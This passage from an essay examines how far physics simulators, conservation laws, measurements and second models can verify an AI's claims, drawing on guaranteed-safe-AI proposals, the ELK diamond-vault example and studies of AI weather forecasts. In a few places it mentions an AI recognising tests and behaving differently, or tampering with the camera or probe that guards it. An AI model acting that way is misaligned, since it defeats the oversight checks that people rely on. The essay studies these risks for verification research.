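Nobody can predict from physics what a robber will choose to do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest partly getting round this by listing everything a person might do and requiring a safety claim to hold in every case. A simulator could then check the claim that nobody with hand tools can open the vault in under an hour, by trying each tool at each point on the door. It couldn't check that nobody will turn up with explosives, or that the list of tools is complete.

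The list becomes unmanageable when the harm depends on how other people think and respond. Dickson argues that whether a chatbot's answer spreads misinformation depends on who reads it and where they repeat it. Even an authentic photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context.

Claims about causes fail for another reason. Imagine a metal rod with a heater along its length and both ends held at a fixed temperature. Its middle is warmer than its ends by

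ΔT = qL² / (8k),

where q measures the heat supplied, L is the rod's length and k is its conductivity. Suppose ΔT turns out to be twice what engineers expected, and an AI says the heater is running at double strength. The simulator would confirm that this produces the observed temperature. But halving the conductivity would produce it too, at every point along the rod. Agreement with the simulator shows that the AI's explanation is possible, not that it is right. A simulator is more useful against bad explanations, since it can show that a proposed cause is too weak to have had the effect.

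Claims about the AI's own reasoning are even harder to settle, because a simulation of the vault has no variables for what the AI considered or believed. People can rerun the AI itself, but that only reproduces its answer. Christiano and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking about the outside world, specifically whether the camera shows what is really in the room, rather than whether the AI is lying.

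### Finding the diamond among the particles

A simulator cannot settle a question that uses a concept it lacks, even if the question is about the outside world. This is easy to overlook in a program like MuJoCo, because whoever sets up the scene labels an object "diamond" and the program tracks it. The program treats that object as a single rigid body, so if a plan grinds the diamond to dust, no variable in the simulation describes what is left.

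A more detailed simulator might store only a list of every atom's type and position. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² carbon atoms, and no entry in the list is called "the diamond". To find the diamond, someone has to write a rule. The rule might look for carbon atoms that each have four carbon neighbours at the right distances and angles, group the connected ones, and report the group's position.

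This rule would distinguish the diamond from a glass fake, but not from a laboratory-grown diamond cut to the same shape, because the atoms in both diamonds have the same arrangement. The original is distinguished by its history, so the rule would also have to track particular atoms from a time when someone knew which stone was which. People would also have to decide how much of the diamond a robber could chip off before it stopped being the same diamond.

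The direct translator, the reporter that Christiano and colleagues want, has the same task with a predictor whose internal variables nobody chose. One proposal for solving ELK copies the way physicists connect an old theory to a new one. They can prove that general relativity gives Newton's results when gravity is weak and speeds are low, and the proof shows which quantities in the two theories correspond. The proposal is to write down the human model of physics formally, then prove that the predictor's model reduces to it under normal conditions. People could then use the proof as a dictionary, looking up "diamond" to find the corresponding calculation inside the predictor.

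One objection to the proposal is that it assumes unlimited computing power. Another is that the predictor might mix detailed and coarse variables, switch between several models of physics, or use rules of thumb that don't form a theory. Reducing one physical theory to another is also less straightforward than the example suggests. To derive the laws of heat from the motion of atoms, physicists have to choose which details to average over and make an extra assumption about the early universe.

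A reduction can exist even when nobody is close to working it out, as a dispute in the comments on Dickson's essay shows. Steve Omohundro argued that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience. Another commenter replied that nobody has come close to working out how water freezes from the fundamental theory alone, without repeatedly consulting experiments. A third thought that a computer of unlimited power would get the freezing point right, but accepted that even an oxygen nucleus, with its 16 protons and neutrons, was far beyond supercomputers, which could handle about two. Someone would have to write out a dictionary for the predictor, so knowing that one must exist doesn't help.

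The proof would also cover only normal conditions. Many dictionaries could give the same results for ordinary days in the vault but different ones for a theft that relies on unfamiliar physics.

A neural network can also learn the link between a concept and the physical world from examples. Dalrymple and colleagues describe safety rules written in logic that use such a network to recognise which physical states count as "harm", for example. This avoids writing the rule for recognising such states by hand, but people then have to trust the network in situations unlike its examples.

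### Resting safety on a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want to use formal models for much more than checking single claims. In their proposal, called guaranteed safe AI, a world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. Black-box simulators learned from data are near the bottom, models that experts have fully audited are higher, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics are higher still.

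The main argument for proofs is that testing alone can't rule out failures in situations the testers never tried, particularly if an AI can recognise a test and behave differently. A proof covers every case in its model.

Dickson replies that a proof is about symbols, and the world may not match them. His example is the Perseverance Mars rover. Engineers used formal methods to show that bugs would not make its onboard software fail. But by one estimate, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the proof did not cover the rest. Dickson expects the AI threats that matter most, such as engineered viruses, to be too complicated to model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says proving that a piece of DNA is harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

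Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex or chaotic to model, and gave three answers. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. An AI that can carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict their effects, so accurate models must be possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, but a formal model at least makes them explicit.

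Including uncertainty avoids overstating the guarantee but can greatly reduce it. If a model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof about 100 steps warrants about 90% confidence, and a proof about 1,000 steps only 37%. The argument from dangerous plans is weaker, because an attacker has to predict only one route that works, while a defender's model has to cover them all. The point about assumptions seems right, but it supports writing models down rather than expecting strong guarantees from them.

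Defenders also say that the critics attack a broader claim than anyone made. One of Dickson's readers points out that the proposal was for machines that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, not for simulating a whole human body to prove DNA safe. Omohundro adds that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. These arguments are convincing for narrow properties of a designed system, but they don't extend to harm the system might cause elsewhere. Another commenter gives the example of a program that sends a distant server a series of innocuous requests and happens to trigger a bug nobody knew about. To rule that out, the proof would need a model of every server the program might reach.

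*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes RoboGuard, which translates safety rules into logic and uses them to correct a robot's plans. Under the worst attacks its developers tried, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92% to below 3%. This result holds only to the extent that the rules and the model of the robot's surroundings are right.

Learning the world model from data doesn't remove the problem, because people then have to check the learned model against reality, as *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out. A check on random cases may not be enough. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) looks at programs that language models write to simulate games. Developers accept such a program once it predicts every move correctly in a sample of randomly played games. But random play seldom reaches the positions that skilful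 players reach late in a game, so the program can pass and still be wrong about those positions. Some researchers remain hopeful, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a world model together with a formally checkable version of it.

The largest public test of the idea has moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he wrote that the programme had cancelled its plan to fund specialised machine learning because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the needed abilities. The programme would instead build a broader set of verification tools, and his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

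In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says the goal for models of climate, epidemics and the economy may have to shift from correctness to consistency. This would presumably mean checking that a model's parts and evidence fit together. She says the programme moved £18 million to tools, and cybersecurity is now its first priority. She also thinks countries are less likely to agree soon to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", which was an original aim.

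Neither document gives the critics' objections as the reason for these changes. Still, the programme now starts with software, which is itself a set of exact rules, and Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software. The proposal to model the wider world remains open, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

### What partial checks can do

Conservation laws can refute a claim about a system that nobody can simulate in full. Suppose an AI reports that a motor raised a vault's 2-tonne door by 3 metres using a 10 watt-hour battery. Lifting the door takes at least mgh, or 2,000 × 9.81 × 3 ≈ 59,000 joules, which is about 16 watt-hours. The report is false whatever the motor's design, unless something else, such as a counterweight, supplied energy. If the battery had held 20 watt-hours, the check would have shown only that the report was possible.

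It is safer to apply physical laws to an AI's claim than to its method. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained AI models to reconstruct past weather from present weather. The reconstructions are skilful up to 6.5 days back, even though the models appear to break the second law of thermodynamics. The task should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information, and a physics simulator run backwards quickly becomes unstable.

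This seems to happen because the training data leave out small, fast motions, so the models learn the average effect of those motions but not the rapid error growth they cause. Making a model behave more like physics can even make it less accurate. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps is useful for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps has error growth closer to a physics simulator's, but is useful for only 2.0 days.

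People can bound a probability when they know a few facts about the inputs but not the full distribution. For any distribution, the probability of a value at least s standard deviations above the average is at most 1 / (1 + s²). The load that damages the beam is four standard deviations above the average, so damage occurs in at most 1 of every 17 uses. This bound supports an AI's claim that damage occurs in fewer than 10% of uses, but it is far too loose to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

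When neither kind of check can settle a claim, a simulator can still show which measurement would. People simulate each possible explanation and look for a quantity whose simulated values differ by much more than the measurement error. Temperature readings don't help with the hot rod, because both explanations give the same temperatures. But doubling the heater's strength doubles the heat flowing out of the ends, while halving the conductivity leaves that flow unchanged, so one measurement of the flow would show whether the AI was right.

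The same approach works for the diamond. A camera can't distinguish it from a good cubic zirconia fake, but diamond conducts heat hundreds of times better, so a simulation would show a warm probe cooling much faster against the real stone. Simulating other materials would show the test's limits, since moissanite, another common substitute, conducts heat well enough to pass as diamond on many such probes.

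Measurements also have to come from instruments that the AI can't control. An AI that runs the vault might tamper with the probe as easily as with the camera. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because people could end up installing more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

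## When the AI and the simulator disagree, which is wrong?

Suppose an AI says that the steel beam from the earlier example sags about 1 millimetre, and the simulator gives 1.35 millimetres. The disagreement could have any of five causes:

| Cause | How it could happen with the beam |
|---|---|
| The AI is wrong | It used too high a value for the stiffness of steel |
| The simulator is wrong | A programming mistake makes every beam sag a third too much |
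| The inputs are wrong | The beam is really 110 mm high, and someone entered 100 |
| The checkers mistranslated the claim | The AI meant a load a quarter of the way along the beam, which gives a sag of 0.94 mm |
| Ordinary uncertainty | The AI offered a rough estimate that could be off by half a millimetre |

A disagreement can have several causes at once, and both numbers can be wrong. If the true sag is 1.2 millimetres, the AI's figure is too low and the simulator's is too high.

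It makes sense to start with the causes that are quickest to rule out. Measuring the beam and asking the AI where it put the load each take minutes. Checkers can also combine the AI's and the simulator's uncertainties to see whether they explain the gap. If the AI's estimate could be off by 0.5 millimetres and the simulator's by 0.11, the combined uncertainty is √(0.5² + 0.11²) = 0.51 millimetres. The gap of 0.35 millimetres is smaller than that, so it isn't evidence of a mistake. If the AI had claimed to be accurate to 0.1 millimetres, the combined uncertainty would be only 0.15, and the gap would need another explanation.

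The remaining possibilities are that the AI is wrong or that the simulator is. Which is more likely depends on how often each makes errors. If the AI is wrong, that alone does not show that it lied.

### How often is a flag right?

Say that checkers flag a claim whenever the simulator contradicts it. In an invented example, they flag 90% of the AI's false claims and 3% of its true ones. For every 1,000 claims, the results depend on how many are false:

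| Share of claims that are false | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 28.5 | 61% |
| 1% | 9 | 29.7 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 30.0 | 3% |

In general, if a fraction f of the claims are false, then

P(false, given a flag) = 0.9f / (0.9f + 0.03(1 − f)).

The simulator is equally accurate in every row, so it contradicts about the same number of true claims each time, but there are fewer false claims to find. Once fewer than about 3.2% of the AI's claims are false, most flags are wrong. If the AI improves and the simulator stays the same, a growing share of the flags should therefore be the simulator's mistakes.

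If the share of false claims fell from 5% to 1%, checkers would have to cut the share of true claims they wrongly flag from 3% to 0.6% to keep 61% of their flags correct. Answering "cannot say" when the simulator's uncertainty is too large would help.

Flags are useful even when most of them are wrong. In the second row, a flagged claim is 23 times as likely to be false as an average one, so it deserves a closer look. But a system that automatically marked flagged claims as false would be wrong roughly three times in four.

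The calculation also assumes that the simulator catches 90% of false claims however good the AI becomes. That may be optimistic, because the mistakes a better AI still makes may be on hard questions, where the simulator is probably less reliable too.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting provides the best evidence on whether the AI or the simulator is right when they differ, because observations arrive within days. AI models now outperform physics-based ones on many common measures of forecast skill, but researchers disagree about whether they also do so for extreme weather.

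In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For each place and month, they found the most extreme values between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied most of the AI models' training data. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records over land, which gave 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind.

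Over the whole year, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but for record-breaking events HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data.

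Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that even an ideal forecast of the average would show errors that grow in this way. The three AI models each give a single value, and their training pushes it towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with an average of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. The best single forecast is 38°C. On days that break the record, the temperature averages about 41°C, so this forecast looks about 3°C too low. On days that break it by at least 2°C, the forecast looks nearly 5°C too low.

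Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting cases by their outcome can mislead, and ran other tests that also favoured HRES. But when Zhang joined a follow-up study, the ranking turned out to depend on the score. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three AI models on records set in 2022. HRES generally did best on a score that counts only the cases where a record fell. On one that also penalises false alarms, it did considerably worse than the AI models at longer lead times. Their figures imply these results for every 100 heat records that occurred:

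| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora (AI) | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |

Only about one in 1,100 of the twice-daily temperatures in the 2020 data was a heat record, so this is a real case of the base-rate problem. When HRES forecast a heat record, it was wrong 65% of the time, so someone who treated its forecast as proof that an AI was wrong to predict no record would usually have been mistaken. But HRES also correctly forecast about twice as many of the records as either AI model in the table, which matters more to someone issuing heat warnings.

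Much of the AI models' disadvantage disappears when they give a range of outcomes instead of a single value. Forecasters get such a range from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, a Google DeepMind model. When London broke its record on 19 July, every physics forecast made 12 hours earlier was too cool. ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution, so the gap may be smaller now.

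Van Velthoven and colleagues found a similar advantage for AI ensembles on heat, even for temperatures well above the old records, but mixed results for wind. In forecasts of heat records two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement over the physics ensemble came from cases where no record fell, which means it mostly reflected fewer false alarms rather than better prediction of the records themselves.

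### Storms missing from the training data

A new local record may still resemble weather from elsewhere in an AI model's training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by choosing what data to train on. They trained versions of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including cyclones of roughly Category 3 and above. For another, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones. They trained five models on each of five data sets, for a total of 25.

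The test covered 20 storms of roughly Category 5, with pressures below 970 hectopascals. The versions of the model trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones rarely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. Losing a quarter of the training data could not explain these errors, because the version with random gaps in its data did well.

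Standard scores would not have revealed the problem, because all these versions were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather. Nothing in the model's output indicated that its forecasts of strong storms were unreliable either, but a disagreement with a physics-based model could have.

When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean from the training data, the model could partly compensate by learning from storms elsewhere. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms matched the fully trained model on 3 of 13 storms in that region.

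The April 2024 floods in Dubai seem to be a natural example of the same thing. Dubai Airport received 144 millimetres of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier). *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined forecasts of the storm by GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi, three AI models. GraphCast and AIFS predicted it up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the highest amount for the region in their training data. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), Sun and colleagues attribute this to similar storms in other regions. They call it "translocation", to distinguish it from extrapolating to events that are unprecedented everywhere.

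The Dubai study covers only one storm, and the other study tests FourCastNet, an older model, so neither shows how today's best models would handle a cyclone stronger than any on record. Together they suggest that people checking an AI's predictions should look for similar cases anywhere in its training data before deciding how much to trust it.

### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 178 cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They ran about 50 forecasts of each storm with each model and measured how densely the predicted positions clustered around the true one. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than ECMWF's physics ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare from 2025. In the earlier seasons, GenCast did better than the ensemble on 68% of storms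 and FourCastNet 3 on 58%.

The AI models were worse at predicting the storms' strength. In 2025, both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of ECMWF's own estimate.

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported in September that Google DeepMind's model had also beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific so far in the 2026 hurricane season. It had been the most accurate hurricane model of the season up to that point.

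Human forecasters weigh several models to produce an official forecast, so it is not the output of a single simulator. A comparison from the previous season is closer to a test of AI against physics-based models. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the same company's model ranked first for storm tracks in 2025 and the official forecast second. A blend of the best physics-based models, corrected for their known biases, ranked third.

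### Why neither can be the standard everywhere

A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, and AI models have decades of examples of these to learn from, but few examples of the most intense storms. A physics-based model doesn't need past examples of such storms, because its equations apply equally to record-breaking storms and weaker ones. But its approximate formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes introduce errors in both ordinary and extreme weather.

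It seems better to decide in advance whether to trust the AI or the simulator on each kind of question, based on their past records on that kind, than to always trust one of them. Always trusting the simulator would have marked many good AI forecasts of storm tracks wrong in 2025 and 2026. If we had always trusted the AI instead, we would have dismissed any physics-based warning that a storm would become stronger than any in the AI's training data.

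When no observations will ever exist, researchers sometimes treat the simulator as correct by definition. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) did this for the 2017 storm at California's Oroville Dam, replayed in a past and a future climate. It treated a physics simulation as "pseudo-reality" and counted every difference from it as an AI error. In the future climate, two AI models lost almost all of the effect of the changed climate within 24 hours. An error that large probably comes from the AI models, but the method could not have detected a mistake in the simulation.

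AI models also depend on physics-based ones. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that physics models help produce the AI models' training data, their starting conditions and the benchmarks used to rank them. If people stopped maintaining the physics models because the AI performed better, the AI would get worse too.

An AI and a simulator can sometimes do better together than either would alone. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) estimated how often extreme heat waves occur in PlaSim, a simplified climate simulator. They trained an AI on 100 years of PlaSim's weather. By itself, the AI got the frequencies wrong even for heat waves that return every few decades. They then used it only to forecast which PlaSim runs were heading towards a heat wave, so they could copy those runs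 and stop others. With 400 runs, they got frequencies that were accurate for PlaSim, even for events as rare as once in 50,000 years. They did not test whether these frequencies match the real climate.

### When the observations come partly from a model

Even in weather forecasting, it can be hard to say what happened. Thermometers cover only part of the Earth, so forecasters fill the gaps by combining measurements with a physics model. Doing this for past decades with the same version of the model throughout produces a reanalysis, such as ERA5, the usual training data for AI weather models. ECMWF makes a similar estimate of current conditions to start each HRES forecast, and researchers often use that as the truth too.

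ERA5 and the HRES starting conditions, the two datasets used as ground truth, disagree about extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES starting conditions, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Some of the others nearly matched, falling on similar days or in neighbouring places.

AI models tend to do best against the data they learned from. WeatherNext 2, fine-tuned on the HRES starting conditions, clearly beat the physics ensemble when Wessel and colleagues used those conditions as the truth, but its results against ERA5 were mixed. In forecasts for 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics ensemble when judged against ERA5 but came last when judged against the HRES starting conditions.

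This also weakens the evidence that HRES is better at forecasting temperature records. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues judged the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting conditions, which is common practice. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison, judging all the models against the same standard. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when judged against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when its starting conditions were the standard. HRES forecast the strength of record winds more accurately than the AI models under both standards.

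To settle the disagreement, Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 again beat the physics ensemble on heat records, by 10% for forecasts three days ahead and 19% for forecasts three and a half days ahead. The station readings are not a fully independent check, because they had already gone into both ERA5 and the HRES starting conditions. But neither AI model had trained on them directly, and thermometer readings don't depend on a weather model.

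Some errors would remain after switching from one reanalysis to another. Chalumeau and colleagues note that ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. An AI that matched ERA5 perfectly would therefore underestimate them too, and a physics model that predicted them correctly would appear to overestimate them.

### Ways to settle a dispute

A sensitivity study shows whether wrong inputs could explain a disagreement. People vary each input within its plausible range and see whether the simulator ever reaches the AI's answer. To make the simulated beam sag 1 millimetre instead of 1.35, they would have to raise its height from 100 to 110.5 millimetres or the stiffness of the steel from 200 to 270 gigapascals. Steel is never that stiff, and manufacturing errors in a beam's height are never that large, so wrong inputs can't explain this disagreement unless someone measured the wrong beam.

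Weather is much more sensitive to starting conditions. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, found small changes to its starting conditions that would have turned it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which swung west into the US East Coast in 2012. So if an AI and a simulator had disagreed about Fiona's path, slightly different starting conditions could have been the whole reason. But Hakim and Agrawal searched for changes with this effect, so their result doesn't show how likely such a change is. Finding that out would require drawing many random changes of realistic size. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) describes this kind of test for an AI model.

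Another option is to run a second simulator. Suppose again that 1% of the AI's claims are false, and that each simulator contradicts 90% of false claims and 3% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will contradict about 8.1 false claims and 0.9 true ones in every 1,000. A claim that both contradict is then 90% likely to be false, compared with 23% with only one simulator.

A second simulator helps mainly when its errors are independent of the first's. If it also contradicts half of the true claims that the first wrongly contradicts, both will contradict about 15 true claims, and the 90% falls to 35%. The second simulator should therefore use different methods, and preferably come from different people working with different data. A second program that relies on the same approximate formula for turbulence would add little on any question where turbulence matters. A second simulator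 also wouldn't help much if the AI had learned its physics from one of the two.

Measurement is the most reliable way to settle a dispute, and it takes the fewest trials where the predictions differ most relative to the measurement error. For the falling softball, suppose the AI's predictions imply a drag coefficient of 0.5 and the simulator uses 0.3. As before, the predicted fall times differ by 0.09 seconds from 40 metres and 0.37 seconds from 100. Each timing has an error of about 0.1 seconds, and averaging n timings divides that error by √n. To make the difference four times the remaining error, people would need about 20 drops from 40 metres but only two from 100.

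A high tower also has a drawback, because the two predictions often differ most where there is little evidence to support either. The AI predicts 5.4 seconds for the 100-metre drop and the simulator predicts 5.1, but both are wrong if the softball takes 5.8.

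## Is the check still independent when AI builds or exploits the simulator?

A second simulator adds little if it repeats the first one's errors, and the same is true of an AI and the simulator that checks it. Suppose both answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time. In general, if each is wrong with probability p and ρ is the correlation between their errors,

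P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

A correlation of 0.5 raises the figure to about 2.6%. With only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match, so the checkers would count each of these cases as a confirmation:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Chance that a confirmed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.28% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, an answer that the simulator confirms is exactly as likely to be wrong as one that nobody checked.

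To estimate the correlation between the AI's errors and the simulator's, people can give both of them questions with known answers and count how often both fail. In 1,000 questions, they should expect two or three joint failures if the errors are independent and about 26 if the correlation is 0.5. The estimate holds only for similar questions, and it may be too low for harder ones.

### Simulators that language models write

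Language models can now write whole simulators, and these may contain the same misunderstandings as the AI under test. Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) studied such simulators in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*. Their examples were loan applications, a pharmacy, a factory and a computer cluster, all treated as business and IT processes rather than physical systems. A language model reads a document that states the rules of the process and records what happened, then writes a program that can answer what-if questions about the process.

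People usually check such a program by seeing whether it reproduces the recorded history. In the loan example, every applicant had spent exactly one day filling in a form. One program reproduced every recorded outcome, and the platform that built it gave it a perfect score. But the program ignored the durations in the records and always used one day. For a hypothetical applicant who finished in one second, its answer was a day late. No comparison with the records could have exposed this error, because the recorded duration never varied.

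Abdul-Muumin and colleagues built Vouch, a library that accepts or rejects each answer separately. It first turns the question into a structured change, such as "one technician is unavailable from 8:00 to 12:00", and checks that the change makes sense for this process. It then checks that the program reproduces the relevant history. Next, it tests how the program handles that kind of change. For a change in duration, it might add an hour to another applicant's work and check that this changes that applicant's results but nothing earlier. If a program fails a test, Vouch also rejects its later answers about the same kind of change.

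The main results cover 62 programs written by two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The team asked them test questions whose correct answers it had computed separately, which gave 7,056 pairs of a program and a question:

| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Pairs with an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own check | 277 | 90.0% |
| Reproducing history | 207 | 85.1% |
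| Vouch | 5 | 80.1% |

Randomly refusing answers until only 80.1% of pairs remained would still have let through about 246 wrong answers. Vouch also rejected 430 of the 6,075 correct answers. Nearly all of its advantage over the history check came from one of the three platforms. On the other two, Vouch and the history check each left only five wrong answers.

Several AI-written programs can make the same mistake even when they are built separately, so it is risky to treat their agreement as independent confirmation. One question was when a loan case would finish if 30% of cases took one route at a decision point and 70% took the other. The correct answer was 207,014 seconds, but six programs, built separately by the two Claude models, all returned 47,253 seconds. They did not apply the new percentages and simply returned the recorded time, so a majority vote among them would have selected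 the wrong answer.

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark has an independence problem. Claude models helped write the reference simulator for the loan and pharmacy questions, and another Claude model wrote the program that checked it. If all of them misread a rule in the same way, the scores would not show it. Other models and some worked examples matched the reference answers, which makes a shared misreading less likely.

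Vouch also stopped being useful when the rules changed. After the team added one worker to a pool, every program failed to reproduce the new history, and Vouch accepted no answers. A cruder check did better. It accepted an answer only if Claude Haiku, reading the rules without any program, reached the same one. It accepted answers to 47% of the questions, and none were wrong.

The same kind of test works for physics. Doubling the load on the steel beam should double the simulated sag, doubling the beam's length should increase the sag eightfold, and moving the whole beam a metre to the left should change nothing. These tests don't require knowing the correct sag, and they would catch a program that ignored the load. But a program that made every beam sag a third too much would pass all three, so catching that error requires a known answer or a measurement.

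Evidence from factory simulation supports keeping some known answers to check against. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had an AI agent build models of machines and production lines from written descriptions. It succeeded in 93 of 108 attempts, taking about two minutes each. In all the remaining failures, the model ran normally but gave wrong results, and only comparison with reference models caught all of them.

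AI-built simulators can also expose errors in human-built ones. In the same study, an agent rebuilt an expert's published model of a robotised welding workshop, once in the researchers' own simulator and once as ordinary code. The agent had not repeated an error in the original, so comparing the models exposed it. After the researchers corrected the error, the agent's models agreed with the expert's to within 1%.

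### Learned replacements for a simulator

A surrogate is a fast model that people use in place of a slow simulator. To make one, they run the simulator on many sets of inputs and train a model, usually a neural network, to predict the outputs. The surrogate may then predict in a fraction of a second what the simulator took hours to compute. PhyVer used a surrogate of this kind to compute the forces between atoms.

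A very simple surrogate shows how this can fail. It is a quadratic curve through the softball's simulated fall times from 20, 40 and 60 metres, with a drag coefficient of 0.5. Between 20 and 60 metres, the curve matches the simulator to about a hundredth of a second. For a drop of 300 metres, the curve gives about 2.3 seconds, which is less than the fall time from 40 metres, while the simulator gives 12.4 seconds. The simulator may be wrong about a real softball at that height, but it still solves the equation for a falling body, whereas the curve only extends a shape fitted to three points.

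This mistake is easy to spot because the answer is absurd, but a neural network with hundreds of inputs can be just as wrong while giving a plausible answer. People therefore have to check whether the question resembles the simulator runs the surrogate learned from, and whether measurements support the simulator in that range of conditions.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a surrogate "shifts the verification burden" without removing it. Someone still has to compare the surrogate's output with the full calculation or with observations. A surrogate may provide a confidence score, but the model estimates that score from cases like those in its training data, and the score can stay high on cases unlike them. The survey adds that the field has no standard way to decide when to accept a surrogate's answer and when to run the more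 demanding check.

They contrast this with executable tests, which either run or visibly fail. That seems too generous to simulators, which can also run when they shouldn't be trusted. Crater ran without an error on foam far larger than its test projectiles, and the faulty factory models ran normally too. The real advantage of a physics simulator is that people can inspect its equations to see what it omits.

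One precaution is to train several surrogates and run the full simulator wherever they disagree. This catches some errors, but surrogates trained on the same runs may all be wrong in the same direction, so rerunning a random sample of the cases where they agree is also worthwhile. If none of 300 sampled cases is wrong, people can be 95% confident that the error rate among cases where the surrogates agree is below 1%.

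### AI that learned from the simulator

The check can also lose its independence if the AI was trained on the simulator later used to test it. Agreement between the AI's predictions and the simulator's output then shows mainly that the AI learned to reproduce the simulator. The AI may have learned true physics too, but only the physics that the simulator captures.

GNoME, a system of neural networks that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, is a large example. Its networks learned from density functional theory (DFT) calculations and proposed new crystals. Further DFT calculations determined which were stable, meaning that no combination of competing materials made from the same atoms has lower energy. The 2023 paper reported 381,000 new stable crystals. This was strong evidence that the networks could predict DFT results, which saves a great deal of computing, but how many of the crystals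 would be stable in a laboratory depended on DFT's accuracy.

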